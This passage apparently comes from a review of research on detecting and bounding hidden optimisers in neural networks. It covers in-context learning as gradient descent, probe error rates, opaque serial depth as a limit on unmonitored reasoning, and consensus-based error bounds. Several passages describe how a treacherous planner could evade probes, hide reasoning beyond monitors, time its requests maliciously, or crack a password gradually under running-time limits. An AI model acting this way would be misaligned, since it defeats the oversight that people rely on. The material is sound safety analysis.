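The main criticism concerns larger models. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi responded to earlier work that included *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), in which von Oswald and others trained transformers directly to solve regression problems from examples. They objected that language models learn to use examples without such training. The 2023 experiments partly answer that objection because they trained models only to predict the next element, though still in artificial sequences.

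Shen and colleagues also examined LLaMA-7B, a real language model. The construction in the 2022 proof would require more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero, and LLaMA's weights are nowhere near that sparse. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, but LLaMA's answers change when the examples in its prompt change order. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt, and this changed the outputs more than reordering the prompt's examples did.

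These results are strong evidence against the claim that all learning from a prompt is gradient descent. Shen and colleagues could not test every part of a language model, so some part could still run a similar process on some tasks. The results also show how reverse engineering can produce a false positive, because it is easy to mistake a proof that suitable weights exist for a description of the weights that training found.

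A different line of research compared the changes that examples in a prompt make to a language model's activations with the changes that fine-tuning makes. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) found a false positive in this work. On one measure of similarity, an untrained network scored at least as high as the trained model on four of five datasets. An untrained network cannot have learned an optimiser, so the measure was picking up something else. There was also reason to doubt the comparison from the start, because in fine-tuning the change to a layer depends on the layers after it, whereas in a forward pass a layer has access only to the layers before it.

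*Context Collapse* (2026) still lists both gradient descent and Bayesian inference as explanations of learning from a prompt. In simple regression tasks the two can give nearly the same predictions, so behaviour alone often won't distinguish between them.

### What a positive result is worth

How far a test result should change our minds depends on how often the test is wrong in each direction. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of networks of some kind contain a planner, and a probe for plans fires on 90% of planners and 40% of non-planners. By Bayes' rule,

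$$P(\text{planner} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.2$$

An intervention is more selective. Suppose it succeeds on 80% of planners and 5% of non-planners.

| Result (invented error rates) | Probability of a planner |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% |
| Probe fires | 20% |
| Probe fires and intervention succeeds | 80% |
| Probe stays silent | 2% |
| Probe stays silent, but it misses half of all planners | 8% |

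The 80% figure assumes that the two tests err independently. That may be false, because researchers often use a probe to decide which activations to change. If the intervention succeeds only on networks where the probe also fires, the probe adds no evidence, and the probability after both tests is 64%.

The last two rows differ only in how often the probe misses a planner. Measuring that rate requires networks already known to be planners, and there are few of them. If a probe detected all 10 known planners it was tested on, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would require testing 59 known planners with no misses. The known planners would also have to resemble the network being tested. A probe that works on Sokoban networks, where a plan lies on a grid, may miss every language model that plans.

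Evidence that a system contains a planner is not enough, because the planner must also have an unintended objective. If one planner in ten had an unintended objective, a system with an 80% chance of containing a planner would have only an 8% chance of containing one with an unintended objective.

### How much a network can compute unseen

A test that finds no hidden optimiser can always have missed one, so some researchers look for limits on how much hidden computation a network could perform. In a standard transformer, each layer passes its results to higher layers, for the current word and later ones, but never to lower layers. Results from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only as a word the model has written. Any chain of reasoning longer than one forward pass must therefore go through the text.

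*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures how many steps a network can compute in sequence without passing through anything people can read. It breaks the network's computation into simple operations and finds the longest such chain in which each operation needs the previous one's result. Parallel work doesn't lengthen the chain, so adding eight numbers takes only three steps, because four pairs are added at once, then two, then one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds on the chain's length range from 4,490 steps for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest.

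In a later version of the measure, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for standard transformers:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\big)$$

*L* is the number of layers, *d* the number of activations per token (a word or part of a word) in each layer, and *S* the length of the text in tokens. A judge with 60 layers of 8,192 activations would have a depth of about 5,160 on a text of 131,072 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60 steps, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Among open-source models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly for years.

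Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards. However, this result describes how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and it does not exclude a small search. Choosing the best of 59,049 positions, as in the ten-move puzzle search, takes only 16 rounds of pairwise comparison. A network wide enough to evaluate all the positions in parallel would need little depth, so the main obstacle would be width. A judge that only weighed a score of 4 against a score of 8 would need even less depth.

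The limit also depends on the model's design. If a model feeds its activations back into itself instead of writing words, its depth is multiplied by the number of such steps. A thousand steps would give the judge a depth of about five million. The limit depends just as much on what counts as readable. A text diffusion model, for example, drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), one such model is 28.6 times as deep as the corresponding ordinary model if its intermediate steps are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as deep if people can read them.

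Sheffield and colleagues count written words as readable even if later training makes the text garbled, so people may be unable to follow the reasoning even when the figure is low. They note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The cause is unclear, though greater depth may have contributed. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

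Depth limits how much computation a model can do unseen, and tests without written reasoning show how much models actually manage. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that models can do without written reasoning. That length has grown about half as fast as the length of software tasks they can do with written reasoning, which an earlier study found to double every 182 days. Some of the questions test recall, so the trend only partly reflects reasoning, but it still suggests that most recent progress has come from written reasoning, which people have some chance of seeing.

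### Bounds on error

Another approach is to accept that a hidden optimiser may exist and prevent it from affecting the output. In 2021, Michael Cohen and co-authors proposed a method in which a system keeps a list of hypotheses, such as the hundred most probable predictors of what a trusted person would do. The system acts only when the hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the person. It then removes the hypotheses that predicted the person's answer incorrectly.

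The guarantee is easy to prove in the simplest case, where every hypothesis makes definite predictions and one hypothesis is always right. The system never acts wrongly, because the right hypothesis would disagree with a wrong action and trigger a request instead. Each request removes at least one hypothesis, so 100 hypotheses lead to at most 99 requests. A malicious hypothesis can imitate the right one or force a request, but it cannot choose an action.

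Neural networks have no comparable guarantee. Gradient descent produces a single network without identifying the others that would have fitted the data equally well, so developers have no alternatives to compare it with in an unfamiliar case. They could train a hundred networks from different random starting points, but those networks would probably share many of their mistakes. If each network had an independent 10% chance of being safe, training 44 would give a 99% chance that at least one was safe, but if safety depended entirely on their shared training method, the chance would stay at 10% however many were trained.

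Demski raises this problem and several others in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. Running a hundred predictors takes a hundred times as much compute as running one. The guarantee requires the list of hypotheses to include one that is never less accurate than its rivals, even by bad luck, and Demski thinks no realistic list would. If the hypotheses are computer programs, the bound limits the number of requests but not when they come, since two programs can agree for an incomputably long time before they differ.

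Demski considers the timing of requests the most serious objection. A malicious hypothesis can still control when the consensus breaks. It could make a self-driving car stop to ask for help during an emergency manoeuvre, or trigger the request when the person is likely to answer badly.

### A formal theory

Demski's larger aim is a theory that could prove that a system contains no hidden optimiser. Demski thinks people too often just refute a particular story about how a mesa-optimiser might arise, for example by pointing out that a network learns only to predict. That does not show that the network contains no mesa-optimiser. A proof would need a precise definition, and Demski suggests one that covers more than the dangerous cases, so that ruling out everything it covers would also rule them out.

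*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* considers four candidates for what to exclude. The broadest is any serious failure in new conditions, and choosing it would make existing theory about generalisation useful. The second refines this by giving more weight to errors at important moments. The other two concern the inside of the network. One is any substantial reasoning after training, and the other is a compact representation of goals. Demski was unsure whether excluding either of these last two would cover every dangerous case.

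The obvious way to exclude a mesa-optimiser is to prove that it must be more complicated than a harmless network that does the same task, so that a preference for simplicity would rule it out. A mesa-optimiser seems to need everything the harmless network has, plus a goal and a way to plan. But the difference shrinks if a network that models people can reuse parts of that model for its own goal and planning, and it may be possible to make any harmless program treacherous by adding a short piece of code.

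Limits on running time can fail in a similar way. Suppose a program will misbehave once it has cracked a certain password, and the limit allows it only a little computation for each output. It can do a small part of the work each time. If the program runs a traffic control system for years, it could crack the password without exceeding the limit on any output.
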